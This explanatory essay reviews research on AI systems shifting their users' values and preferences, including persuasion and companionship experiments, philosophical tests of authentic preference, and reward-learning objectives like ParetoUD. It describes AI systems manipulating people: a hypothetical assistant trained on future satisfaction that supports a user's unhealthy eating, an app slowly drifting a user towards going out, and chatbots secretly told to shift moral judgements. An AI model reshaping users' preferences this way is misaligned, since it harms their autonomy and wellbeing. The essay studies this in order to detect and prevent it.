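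Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, work out when such a loop traps a whole group. In their model, an AI adviser and N − 1 users all try to estimate an unknown quantity. The users combine their own measurements with the adviser's estimate, and the adviser combines its own with theirs. Users treat the adviser as an independent source, although its estimate already includes theirs, so they count their own evidence twice. The adviser then learns from the inflated result. The group becomes confident of a false answer if

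(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is how far the adviser trusts each user, λ₂ is how far each user trusts the adviser, and 1 means trusting the other's estimate as much as one's own. With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough. With one user, the product of the two must exceed 1, so at least one side must trust the other more than itself.

The stricter condition for one user is somewhat reassuring in Mara's case. But the model is about questions with a true answer, where new measurements keep pulling people back towards that answer. If Mara's preference has no fixed value apart from what she wants at the time, nothing would pull her back in the same way.

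### A life without the system

The natural baseline would break the loop if anyone could observe it. Armstrong and colleagues explain its appeal by comparing three instructions an agent could receive about a note in an envelope. If the agent must maximise the reward function that somebody wrote on the note an hour ago, it cannot change what was written. If it must maximise the one that will be there in an hour, it can write the note itself. The third instruction is to maximise the reward function that would have been there in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write a note, but it learns nothing by doing so about what would have been written in its absence.

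These instructions correspond to the initial, final and natural baselines. The natural baseline is attractive because it allows for change and resists tampering, but somebody must specify what would have happened otherwise. When Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea on the child who asks a parent for career advice, they made going to the mother the default, so her answer counted as correct by construction. Carroll and colleagues had a similar difficulty with clickbait. They treated serving ordinary news as their system's way of doing nothing, and admit that this was somewhat arbitrary.

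Even with an agreed default, nobody can watch Mara live the same two years with the app and without it. A randomised trial can compare groups. If people with the app drift by −1.46 on average and people without it by −0.50, the app's average effect is −0.96. But Mara might have drifted by −1.46 without the app, perhaps because she fell in love with a jazz musician, or she might not have drifted at all. The trial gives her assistant reason to suspect that the app changed what she wants, but no way to calculate what she would have wanted without it.

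The comparison also gets worse as more people use AI. If Mara deletes the app and her friends keep theirs, she still receives the invitations that their apps prompt. Suppose the app causes the full drift of −1.46 in its users, and half of that reaches people without it through their friends. The trial would then show a difference of only 0.73, half of the real effect. Comparing whole towns with and without the app would help until people in every town used something similar. After that, the only evidence of life without AI would be old records, which amount to a frozen baseline. People living without AI are also influenced by other things, including advertising and persuasive friends, so their values are not automatically sober.

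### What an alarm can detect

A system can often detect slow drift by comparing distant periods. The earlier alarm used Mara's exact preference, but here the system has to estimate it from her choices. With one choice an evening, an estimate from 90 evenings has a standard error of about 0.23. Her preference falls by 0.18 from one 90-day period to the next, about half the standard error of the difference. The first and eighth periods differ by 1.26, about four times that standard error, so comparing them would almost certainly reveal the change. Fitting a straight line to the whole log reveals the drift sooner, but the slope typically takes about a year to reach twice its standard error. By then her preference has fallen from +1 to about +0.25.

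Sudden changes are easier to link to a cause. Qiu and colleagues used a year of chatbot conversations to check whether the trend in the variety of users' ideas bent on the dates when a new model version replaced an old one. Most other causes change smoothly, so a bend on one of those dates suggests that the new version caused it. They found such bends but call the evidence early-stage. The method is unsuitable for Mara because it is designed to exclude smooth changes, and her drift is smooth.

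An alarm must also tolerate ordinary inconsistency. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons were repeated, and participants changed their answers to these about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, more often when the trade-offs were harder. An alarm that treated every reversal as a change of values would go off often.

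Some of the instability followed a pattern. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to vary at random. Relying on fewer facts could mean someone had worked out what matters or was tired of the task. Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but conclude that choices alone are a poor guide to how and why people change.

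Mara's assistant faces the same difficulty once it has detected her drift. She may have paid off a debt, so saving matters less. She may have grown older and come to value friendship more, as Kanwal and Tran report people tend to. Or the app may have worn down a preference she would have been glad to keep. Showing that the app caused the change would narrow the possibilities but not settle the matter, because good teachers also change what their pupils want. The assistant would hold Mara to what she wanted on day 0 if it reversed every change it detected, and would go along with the app's influence if it accepted them all. To do better, it needs to know how the change came about, which a log of evenings out and at home doesn't record.

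## What experiments show about AI changing its users' values

Mara's drift depends on two assumptions: that each day with the app slightly changes what she wants, and that these changes last. Experiments have begun to test both, but they measure different kinds of change. A chatbot could change Mara's opinion on one question, such as whether a friend treated her badly, or how she ranks her values, such as getting ahead and looking after other people. It could also change her habits or how much she likes talking to AI. One of these could change without the others.

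### Ten minutes with a chatbot

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether talking a decision over with a chatbot changes how people rank their values. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 200 US adults, 50 for each of four groups. Each participant wrote advice on three real dilemmas, one at a time. In one, a person had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner preferred to live.

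Participants used no AI on the first and third dilemmas. On the second, three groups talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing. The chatbots had instructions to help people reason without recommending anything, and these named no values. The fourth group read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

After each piece of advice, participants rated how much they resembled 19 short descriptions of people, on a scale from 1 to 6. Rahman and colleagues combined the ratings into a score for personal focus:

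(4·OC + 3·SE) / 7 − (5·CO + 5·ST) / 10

OC is openness to change, SE is self-enhancement (such as achievement and power), CO is conservation (such as security and tradition), and ST is self-transcendence (concern for others). Each is an average rating minus the person's average rating of all 19 descriptions. A positive score means the person rates personal interests above social ones.

All four groups started slightly on the social side. After the conversation, the ChatGPT group had moved 0.43 points further towards personal focus than the group that only read, the Claude group 0.38 and the Gemini group 0.31 (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). Most of the change was in self-enhancement, and people did not report caring much less about others. By the next task, the differences from the reading group were between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was statistically significant.

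About a third of that convergence came from the reading group, which moved 0.11 points towards personal focus, while the chatbot groups fell back by 0.20 to 0.27. Answering questions about values can shift people's priorities, which may explain the reading group's movement. The conversations also took a few minutes longer than the reading, so extra time to think could have caused some of the original shift. Because everyone saw AI-written text, the experiment does not show how people would have ranked their values after thinking alone.

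An assistant could deal with a shift this brief by waiting. If Mara asks a chatbot whether to go out and decides immediately, the conversation may partly shape her choice, as a glass of wine might. This evidence suggests that by the next task, she would rank her values roughly as she would have without the conversation.

### Opinions and moral judgements

Changes in opinion on particular questions can last longer. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and others (2023) in which people wrote with an AI assistant that favoured one side of a debate. Afterwards, the participants' stated attitudes leaned towards that side. In later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and others (2026), most people did not notice the influence, and warning them did not reduce it. The interactive assistant also changed attitudes more than the same suggestions presented as fixed text.

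In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people read scenarios, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, and rated how immoral each act was on a 9-point scale. They then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that was secretly instructed to change their ratings. It argued for leniency if a person's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Participants discussed four other scenarios with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics.

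| Chatbot's aim | Before | Just after | 14 to 16 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Stricter (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| No moral aim (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The shifts were still there two weeks later. Teng and colleagues also report that the shifts grew, but they found no significant difference between ratings just after the conversation and ratings at follow-up. Both average shifts were towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way on a second measurement anyway. Teng and colleagues say further analyses ruled out this explanation. The chatbot had a weak and inconsistent influence on how severely people wanted to punish the acts.

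This is good evidence that the effects of deliberate persuasion can last after a conversation ends, but the title's claim about moral values is too broad. Someone can become more lenient about a particular manager while caring about fairness as much as before. Mara's app also has no instructions to argue with her.

The evidence on flattery is mixed. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment by Myra Cheng and others in which a single conversation with a flattering chatbot made people less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. But in Ibrahim and colleagues' own preregistered test with 1,099 people, one conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more, or take that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one did. The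 test measured different judgements from Cheng's, so it was not an exact replication, but it gives reason to doubt that flattery distorts social judgement in general.

### A month of daily conversation

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI to study people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics, or anything they liked. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose to talk to AI about personal matters, and separately whether they would choose to talk to a human, so they could choose both.

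| Assigned topic | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

The overall changes were small, at 0.12 standard deviations each. The comparison between topics is more informative. After adjusting for people's initial preferences, the odds of choosing AI were three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group. Everyone used ChatGPT for a month, so familiarity alone cannot explain the difference, and the content of the conversations apparently mattered.

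The study has serious gaps. Shi and colleagues analysed only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mostly because the others missed sessions or surveys. At the start, many more people in the personal group than in the non-personal group would choose AI. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large if the groups were about equal in size, so dropout may have left groups that were not fully comparable. No participant went without AI or answered the question again after a period away from ChatGPT.

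The result also does not show that ChatGPT distorted anyone's values. In two shorter experiments by the same researchers, people who spent five minutes with a chatbot found it more supportive than they had expected. Participants in the longer study may similarly have learned that AI was better company than they thought, which is a good reason to choose it more often.

The short experiments also suggest that people's preferences depend on whom they have just talked to. Of the people who had just talked to an AI, 70.1 per cent chose AI for next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a human stranger. Most of that difference came from the human conversations. By the researchers' counts, the share preferring AI fell from 62 to 45.5 per cent in the human group and rose only from 68 to 70.1 per cent in the AI group.

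### A steady drift or an early step

Two measurements a month apart cannot show whether a preference is drifting. In Mara's units, the personal group's preference for AI rose by an average of about 0.018 a day, nine times as fast as her imagined drift. At that pace, 99 per cent of the group would choose AI within ten months, which is hardly plausible. The whole change could equally have happened in the first week.

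Studies with more frequent measurements give some support to an early shift that then persists. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. The chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas. On a 7-point scale, the flattering group was 0.37 points (about 0.19 standard deviations) closer than the neutral group to preferring AI over friends and family for advice. This difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks.

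*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) compared repeated use with a single conversation. The researchers adjusted a model's internal workings to produce versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. In one trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 people had a single conversation with one and answered questions a month later.

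After a month of daily use, people with the warmer versions scored 5.8 points higher than those with the colder ones on a 100-point scale of wanting AI companionship in future. When people had a single conversation and answered a month later, the difference was 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. This contrast is the best evidence that repetition matters. But Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, and the daily users answered while their conversations were still fresh, so their stronger interest might also have faded after a month's gap.

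Some other changes in the month-long trial looked more like drift. Participants' sadness when conversations ended rose by 1.9 points a week, and faster with the warmer versions, but most of the rise came in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. The warmer versions also lost much of their appeal, going from 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session to 4 points more by the twentieth. Some people therefore wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, so an assistant should not take growing use as proof of growing enjoyment.

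Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. How close people felt to the chatbot and how competent they thought it was changed mainly with repeated use rather than with whether it knew personal details about them. Because every group talked to a chatbot, the study cannot separate the effect of using AI from that of answering the same questions every day.

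### Habits and null results

There is less evidence that AI changes what people do. In the three-week study, users of the flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). But the two groups spent about as much time with other people and did not differ in intellectual humility, or openness to being wrong. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a warmer chatbot had no detectable effect on people's social or emotional health.

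These results count against large, rapid changes in behaviour, but they provide little evidence about a drift as slow as Mara's. Over three weeks, her preference for saving would fall from +1 to about +0.96, and the share of evenings on which she saves would fall from 73.1 to 72.3 per cent. If a trial had 341 people in each group, the average in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, and each person recorded a week of evenings, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be at least 1.3 percentage points. The trial would almost certainly miss a change of 0.8 points. After two years, the difference would be more than 30 points.

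### When a fading shift never fades

How much a temporary influence matters depends on how often it recurs. Suppose each day's conversation moves Mara's preference by s towards going out, and a share r of any accumulated shift remains the next day. If she talks to the app daily, the shift she carries into each new conversation approaches

s · r / (1 − r)

With s at 0.1, this gives:

| Share remaining after a day | Long-run shift before each conversation | Shift after 30 days without the app |
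|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.1 | Almost 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| 100% | Grows by 0.1 a day | Never shrinks |

If none of the shift remains the next day, the baseline rule is safe as long as the assistant doesn't take the baseline just after a conversation. If 90 per cent remains, every morning's baseline is off by almost as much as Mara's original preference of +1. Her values would recover within weeks if she stopped using the app, but while she uses it daily, the assistant has no unaffected day to observe. The shift keeps growing, as in the drift argument, only if all of it remains.

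The shift in value priorities that Rahman and colleagues measured was gone by the next task, so these priorities seem to belong near the top of this table. The moral judgements in Teng and colleagues' experiment belong nearer the bottom, because the shift in them had not detectably faded after two weeks. It is unknown how much of the shift in people's taste for AI remains. The drift argument is therefore plausible for some opinions and for attachment to AI, but no experiment here shows a lasting, cumulative change in how people rank their values.

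Such shifts probably add up less simply than they do in the model, where every conversation pushes equally hard in the same direction. People may get used to a chatbot, or discuss a job one day and a sick parent the next.

### Designs that could tell these cases apart

A trial could separate these cases by randomly assigning people to use no AI, to use it daily for six months, or to use it daily for three months and then stop for three. The researchers would measure everyone's values each month, before any conversation with the AI that day. If the shifts vanish overnight, the groups will not differ. If the shifts fade more slowly but daily use renews them, people will differ from the no-AI group while they use AI daily, but not long after they stop. If the shifts last, the group that stopped will still differ from the no-AI group.

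Without a comparison group that doesn't use AI, researchers could mistake the effects of age, news or repeated questioning for an effect of AI. They also need repeated measurements to distinguish a one-time early change from a continuing drift, and a period away from the system to distinguish a permanent shift from one that daily use keeps renewing.

| Study | Length of use | AI-free group | Measurements | Period away from the chatbot |
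|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | One session | No | Three | One task |
| Teng and colleagues | One session | No; a neutral chatbot | Three | About two weeks |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Five days | No | Daily | None |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Three weeks | Yes, but surveyed only at the start and end | Weekly | None |
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | No; a separate single-conversation trial | Daily and weekly | A month, in the single-conversation trial only |
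| Shi and colleagues' ChatGPT study | 28 days | No | Two | None |

None of them combines all three features, and none lasts longer than a month. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a review of how researchers study long-term use of AI, finds similar gaps elsewhere. Controlled trials typically last weeks and lose participants, and people may behave differently when they know researchers are reading their conversations. Usage logs cover natural behaviour over longer periods, but companies own most of them, and researchers cannot tell from logs alone whether the AI or something else in a person's life caused a change. The review also covers simulated users, which pose no risk to anyone but become less realistic over long periods.

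Donated chat histories could help if researchers combined them with random assignment and regular questions about values. An AI-free group would still be hard to maintain. A third of the participants in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial had already used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year. Ibrahim and colleagues gave their AI-free group nothing to do between surveys, but its members may still have used chatbots at home. A longer trial would have to persuade some people to give up chatbots for months, or at least record how much they used them.

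## Other ways to tell which behaviour to trust

A trial can measure how much AI changes its users on average, but Mara's assistant would still have to decide which of her evenings to learn from. If neither her behaviour on most evenings nor a baseline state is a reliable guide, the assistant could ask her which wants she accepts on reflection, look into how she came to have them, follow instructions she gave in advance, or remove the influence for a while and see what she does.

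### What a person accepts on reflection

Under an endorsement rule, a person's own values are the ones she accepts after thinking them over. The rule works best for someone who regularly disowns what she does. If Mara goes out on 90 evenings in 100 and regrets it every Sunday, counting her evenings favours going out, while endorsement favours saving. The assistant doesn't need most episodes to be sober, or any drug-free days, so it could tell Frankfurt's unwilling addict from his willing one. It can also separate a drug's welcome effects from its unwelcome ones, as with Tess and the Parkinson's patient who took up gambling.

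But an influence can change a person's judgement along with their behaviour. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant was rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, so it supports her unhealthy eating. She ends up content and approves of what it did, although she would have been horrified beforehand. Mara's drift could end the same way, with her going out most evenings and seeing nothing wrong with it.

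Some philosophers, such as Roderick Firth in 1952, try to avoid this problem by appealing to the judgement of an ideal observer with complete knowledge. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach such a state. If they are right, the assistant could never observe what Mara would endorse in it. Somebody would have to guess, and the guess would probably reflect their own view of how she should live.

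A more practical version is to ask the person in several states and trust only the answers that agree. Tess does fairly well on this test, because she had been off Prozac for eight months when she asked to go back on it. But reflection can also create the preference it is supposed to reveal. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that someone browsing a film service probably has no ranking of most of the films, and they count settling on one as a change of preference. Wu's participants defended answers they had rejected minutes earlier, which is another reason not to rely on a single considered reply.

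### How the value came about

Under a historical rule, whether a value is a person's own depends on how she came to hold it, not on whether she endorses it now. The philosopher John Christman proposed such a rule in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). On his account, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. She must also reflect without deceiving herself, and her lack of resistance must not come from something that stops her from reflecting.

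Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) contains the best-known argument for considering how a person acquired their values. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely long hours because she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is equally talented but prefers a fuller life, until her dean has brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values. The two women now want and would endorse the same things, yet most people would say that only Ann's devotion is her own. According to Mele, Beth's devotion is not her own because the brainwashing bypassed her capacity to control her own mind and she had not arranged it herself.

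Whether the person arranged the change helps to distinguish cases involving medication. Prozac did not persuade Tess of anything, but she took it hoping to feel different. The man with Parkinson's disease took his drug to move more easily, and the gambling was a side effect. A historical rule can therefore separate two cases that the majority and baseline rules treat alike, without first assuming that thrift is better than betting.

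Applying the rule to Mara's drift requires information that hardly anyone has. She would need to know what the app recommended, why, and how she would have changed without it. A trial could measure only how the app changes people on average.

Even with a complete history, Mara would be judging it after two years of the app's influence, and she may not mind how it worked on her. Christman's condition on reflection is meant to exclude such a verdict if the app has damaged her ability to reflect, but an app could leave that ability intact and change only how much she minds. The assistant would then have to decide whether the app caused her indifference, although the rule was supposed to settle that.

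People can also object to how they acquired a value and still hold it for good reasons. Mara might learn that her thrift began with her parents' shouting about money, object to the shouting, and still think saving is wise. Christman's later book *The Politics of Persons* (2009) handles this better, because its test is whether a person would feel alienated from the value in light of its history. But this test brings back much of the endorsement rule, along with the problem of when to ask the person.

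### Instructions given in advance

Mara could settle the question by telling the assistant beforehand which state's wishes to follow. Psychiatry has a developed version of this rule called the self-binding directive, in which a person instructs clinicians to overrule her if she refuses treatment during a future severe episode. These directives are also called Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens.

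In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021), Gergel, Das and colleagues surveyed people on the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. Of the 932 respondents who reported a diagnosis, 77 per cent thought a self-binding directive was a good idea, 13 per cent were neutral and 10 per cent were against it. The researchers then analysed the reasons that 565 of the respondents gave.

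| Reason | Supporters (463) | Opponents (65) |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking becomes distorted during illness | 89% | 12% |
| Thinking during illness is still valid | 2% | 40% |
| Practical benefits, such as ensuring treatment | 13% | 2% |
| Overruling someone harms their rights or autonomy | Under 1% | 40% |
| Problems with drafting or use, such as going out of date | 14% | 51% |

Most supporters described a clear shift into a different way of thinking. If they are right, bipolar episodes suit this rule well, because other people can recognise when the directive applies. But one opponent enjoyed being manic, felt productive, and reported doing far more damage when depressed. It would be wrong to treat all of this person's episodes alike, though a directive limited to depression might be right.

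The 77 per cent probably overstates support among people with bipolar disorder. Fewer than 6 per cent of the mailing list completed the survey, and people who like planning ahead may have been more willing to respond. The question also began with a statement that some people think the idea is good. More importantly, most respondents were presumably well when they answered. One supporter recalled having very different views when last detained in hospital. The survey is good evidence that many people want the choices they make when well to take priority, but it can't show that they would still want this when unwell.

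This leaves the objection that an earlier self has no authority over a later one. Philosophers have debated this most in connection with dementia. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that the wishes a person formed while competent should govern her care after she loses her judgement. Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors should attend to the patient in front of them, whose interests may have changed and who may have little psychological connection to the person who formed those wishes.

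The objection is weaker when the person who wrote the directive later returns to the state she wrote it in. Someone who recovers from a manic episode has to live with its debts, and she can revise her directive if she resents what it led to. Someone with advanced dementia won't recover to do either. By this standard, Mara has a reasonable claim to give instructions about the evenings when she drinks wine, because she will be sober again by morning. Her claim over herself in two years' time is much weaker, because the Mara of day 0 may never return to reconsider the instruction. Drift also has no onset to trigger it.

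There is also a limit to how far an assistant could act on Mara's instructions. Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues (2023), in *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, reviewed 50 articles and found that supporters appeal to the autonomy of the people who write directives. According to King's College London's *A systematic review of the reasons behind self binding directives*, the reviewers want pilot projects to include help with drafting, independent review and an assessment of whether the person can still make the decision. Mara can still make decisions after two glasses of wine, so the psychiatric argument doesn't justify the assistant blocking her card. The assistant could still use her instruction as evidence. It would learn only from the evenings she told it to trust and wouldn't restrict her on the others.

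### Taking the influence away for a while

In a planned interruption, the assistant or a researcher removes the influence on a person for a fixed period. This creates episodes verified to be free of the influence, and what she does in them counts as evidence of her values. Unlike the other rules, this one doesn't rely on her opinion of herself.

The best-known experiments of this kind concern social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned some users to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. These users spent more time with friends and family, and more time watching television alone. They reported greater well-being and became less politically polarised, though they knew less about the news. After the experiment, they valued Facebook less than people who had kept it, and they used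 it much less.

An assistant that estimated Facebook's value to these users from their behaviour before the break would therefore have set the figure too high for them afterwards. Habit may have inflated the earlier value, and the break may have let people see what Facebook was really worth to them. Or they may have lost touch with the groups that made it worthwhile, so it became less useful. The lasting fall in use shows that the change was more than a passing mood, but it can't show which explanation is right, because both predict it.

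Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, ran two larger experiments before the 2020 presidential election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid 27 per cent of participants to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest to stay off for one. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users. The Instagram result was no longer significant after a correction for the many outcomes in the study. The average psychological intervention in one large review improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations.

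Phone records from the later experiments show that people who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved in other apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it in other apps. If Mara gives up one app and fills her evenings with another that encourages her to go out, she is still under the kind of influence the assistant is worried about. The experiments also included only people willing to leave for $25 a week, so those most attached to the platforms were missing. And each participant left while nearly everyone they knew stayed, which is different from a whole group of friends leaving together.

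The length of the break matters too. A four-week break gives the assistant 28 evenings, enough to detect a preference of about +0.6 or stronger if the influence stops at once. But suppose 90 per cent of any shift remains the next day, so that daily use holds Mara 0.9 below her own preference. The shift then takes three weeks to fall to 0.1, leaving only seven usable evenings. That is enough to detect a preference of about +1.2 or stronger, but too few to detect Mara's if it is still +1, as it was before the app.

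Some effects will not fade however long Mara waits. She will want the same things on the last day of the break as on the first whether the app has changed her permanently or not at all. A break also can't bring back the friends who stopped calling or make her forget what she has learned.

| Rule | Medication | Company | Addiction | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Useful if the answer is the same on and off the drug | Reveals hidden boredom if she can answer privately | Useful if the answer is the same before and after a dose | The judgement may drift too |
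| History | Separates a change the patient sought from a side effect | She may not mind that teasing gave her a taste for karaoke | Helps if a doctor's false assurance led to the first use | Needs a history nobody has, and a judge the app has not changed |
| Advance instructions | The patient may not foresee life on the drug | She can write them alone, but colleagues will see the result | Suit cravings that come and go, though a calm person underestimates them | No onset to trigger them, and they go out of date |
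| Interruption | Risks withdrawal and relapse | Removes the pressure and the shared activity together | The first days may be withdrawal | Reveals only the part of the shift that fades |

The rules work better together. Mara could agree in advance to spend one month a year without the app. Near the end of that month, she would look at a record of how her evenings have changed and say what she thinks of the change. If she rejects it both then and after going back to the app, the assistant has good reason to stop treating the later evenings as evidence of what she values. If her answers differ, the assistant has to act without knowing which one to trust.

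### Acting without choosing one answer

An assistant can keep several candidate reward functions, such as those on the list that list-decodable learning produces, and look for actions that are acceptable under all of them. Carroll and colleagues propose an objective of this kind, ParetoUD, in which UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ

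where EU_θ is the expected total reward as a person in cognitive state θ would score it. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that no other passing policy improves on, meaning that none is at least as good for every θ and better for some θ. Carroll and colleagues point out that each of the other objectives they compare can lead to a policy that some version of the person considers worse than having no system at all.

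Suppose the assistant has two hypotheses about Mara. In one, she values an evening of saving 2 units more than an evening out, and in the other she has the opposite preference. Any policy that changes only how many evenings she goes out is better for her under one hypothesis and worse under the other. The assistant was supposed to learn from the log whether she would rather save or go out, but ParetoUD does not let it steer her towards either on any of the 100 evenings. It can still find her a cheaper taxi on the 30 evenings when she is going out anyway, or cancel a subscription she has forgotten, because saving that money is good for her under both hypotheses.

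A richer description of what Mara wants can let the assistant encourage more changes. The objective compares whole policies, so a policy may include something a candidate dislikes if other parts of the policy make up for it. Suppose the saver gains 5 units from each casino night that Mara skips and loses 1 from each extra dinner with friends, while the sociable Mara loses 1 and gains 3. Replacing a casino night with a dinner is then worth 4 to the saver and 2 to the sociable Mara, so the assistant may encourage it. The assistant doesn't need to know whether a unit means the same to both, because it compares each candidate's scores only with that candidate's other scores.

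Such trades may be rare, and each additional candidate makes them rarer. If each candidate independently approved of half of the possible policies, two candidates would both approve of a quarter of them, five would all approve of about 3 per cent, and ten would all approve of about one in a thousand. Real candidates would agree more often, since hardly any version of Mara wants to pay for a forgotten subscription. But in Carroll and colleagues' examples of Bob, Derek, Diana and clickbait, ParetoUD permits only doing nothing.

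The objective also rules out any policy the person would reject in some state they could reach, even a state that only manipulation would produce. Bob can block a policy as effectively after being converted as he can in his natural state. Carroll and colleagues accept that the objective is conservative, and suggest that where it permits nothing, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

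Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, offer a rule that always gives an answer. They consider every reward function r that fits the data and choose the option x with the least bad worst case:

minimise over x the maximum over r of L(r, x)

L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward function. In planning, it is the best achievable total reward minus the total reward that x achieves.

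Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the approach with a simulated agent who cares about three kinds of object along a road, and estimate how much more the agent values a policy of always steering right than one of always steering left. Six pieces of feedback are consistent with any value from −0.62 to 1.02, so the method's estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. The true value was 0.39. A method that picked an arbitrary reward function consistent with the feedback could be wrong by as much as 1.64. Using the midpoint halves the worst possible error, but the range includes zero, so the feedback doesn't establish which policy the agent prefers. Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more feedback when the worst possible error is still too large to accept.

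The rule gives a strange result when applied to planning for Mara. The table shows the average loss per evening under each candidate, assuming that the assistant can steer her and that being steered is not itself a loss under either candidate.

| Policy | Evenings of saving in 100 | Loss if she is a saver | Loss if she is sociable | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | 70 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
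| Steer her to an even split | 50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Always steer her to save | 100 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Always steer her out | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

ParetoUD permits only the first policy. The second policy has the least bad worst case. Under it, the assistant gets Mara out of the house on 20 extra evenings because it doesn't know what she wants. If she is a saver, she would have been better off without the assistant.

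The second result also depends on a common scale. Halving all of the sociable Mara's scores doesn't change her preferences, but the least bad policy then has Mara saving on 67 evenings instead of 50. Lazzati and Metelli restrict every reward to the range from 0 to 1. This makes the calculation possible, but it doesn't show that a full point means as much to one candidate as to another. ParetoUD is the safer choice for an assistant that might be wrong about which candidate to side with.

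Doing nothing is less safe when something else is influencing Mara, because it lets the app keep making her keener to go out each day. Blocking the app would please the Mara of day 0 but annoy the Mara of day 730, so ParetoUD forbids it. ParetoUD is more likely to allow showing her a graph of how her evenings have changed, since the graph takes a minute to read and leaves the decision to her. But if the graph would persuade her to stay in more often, the later Mara could object to that too.
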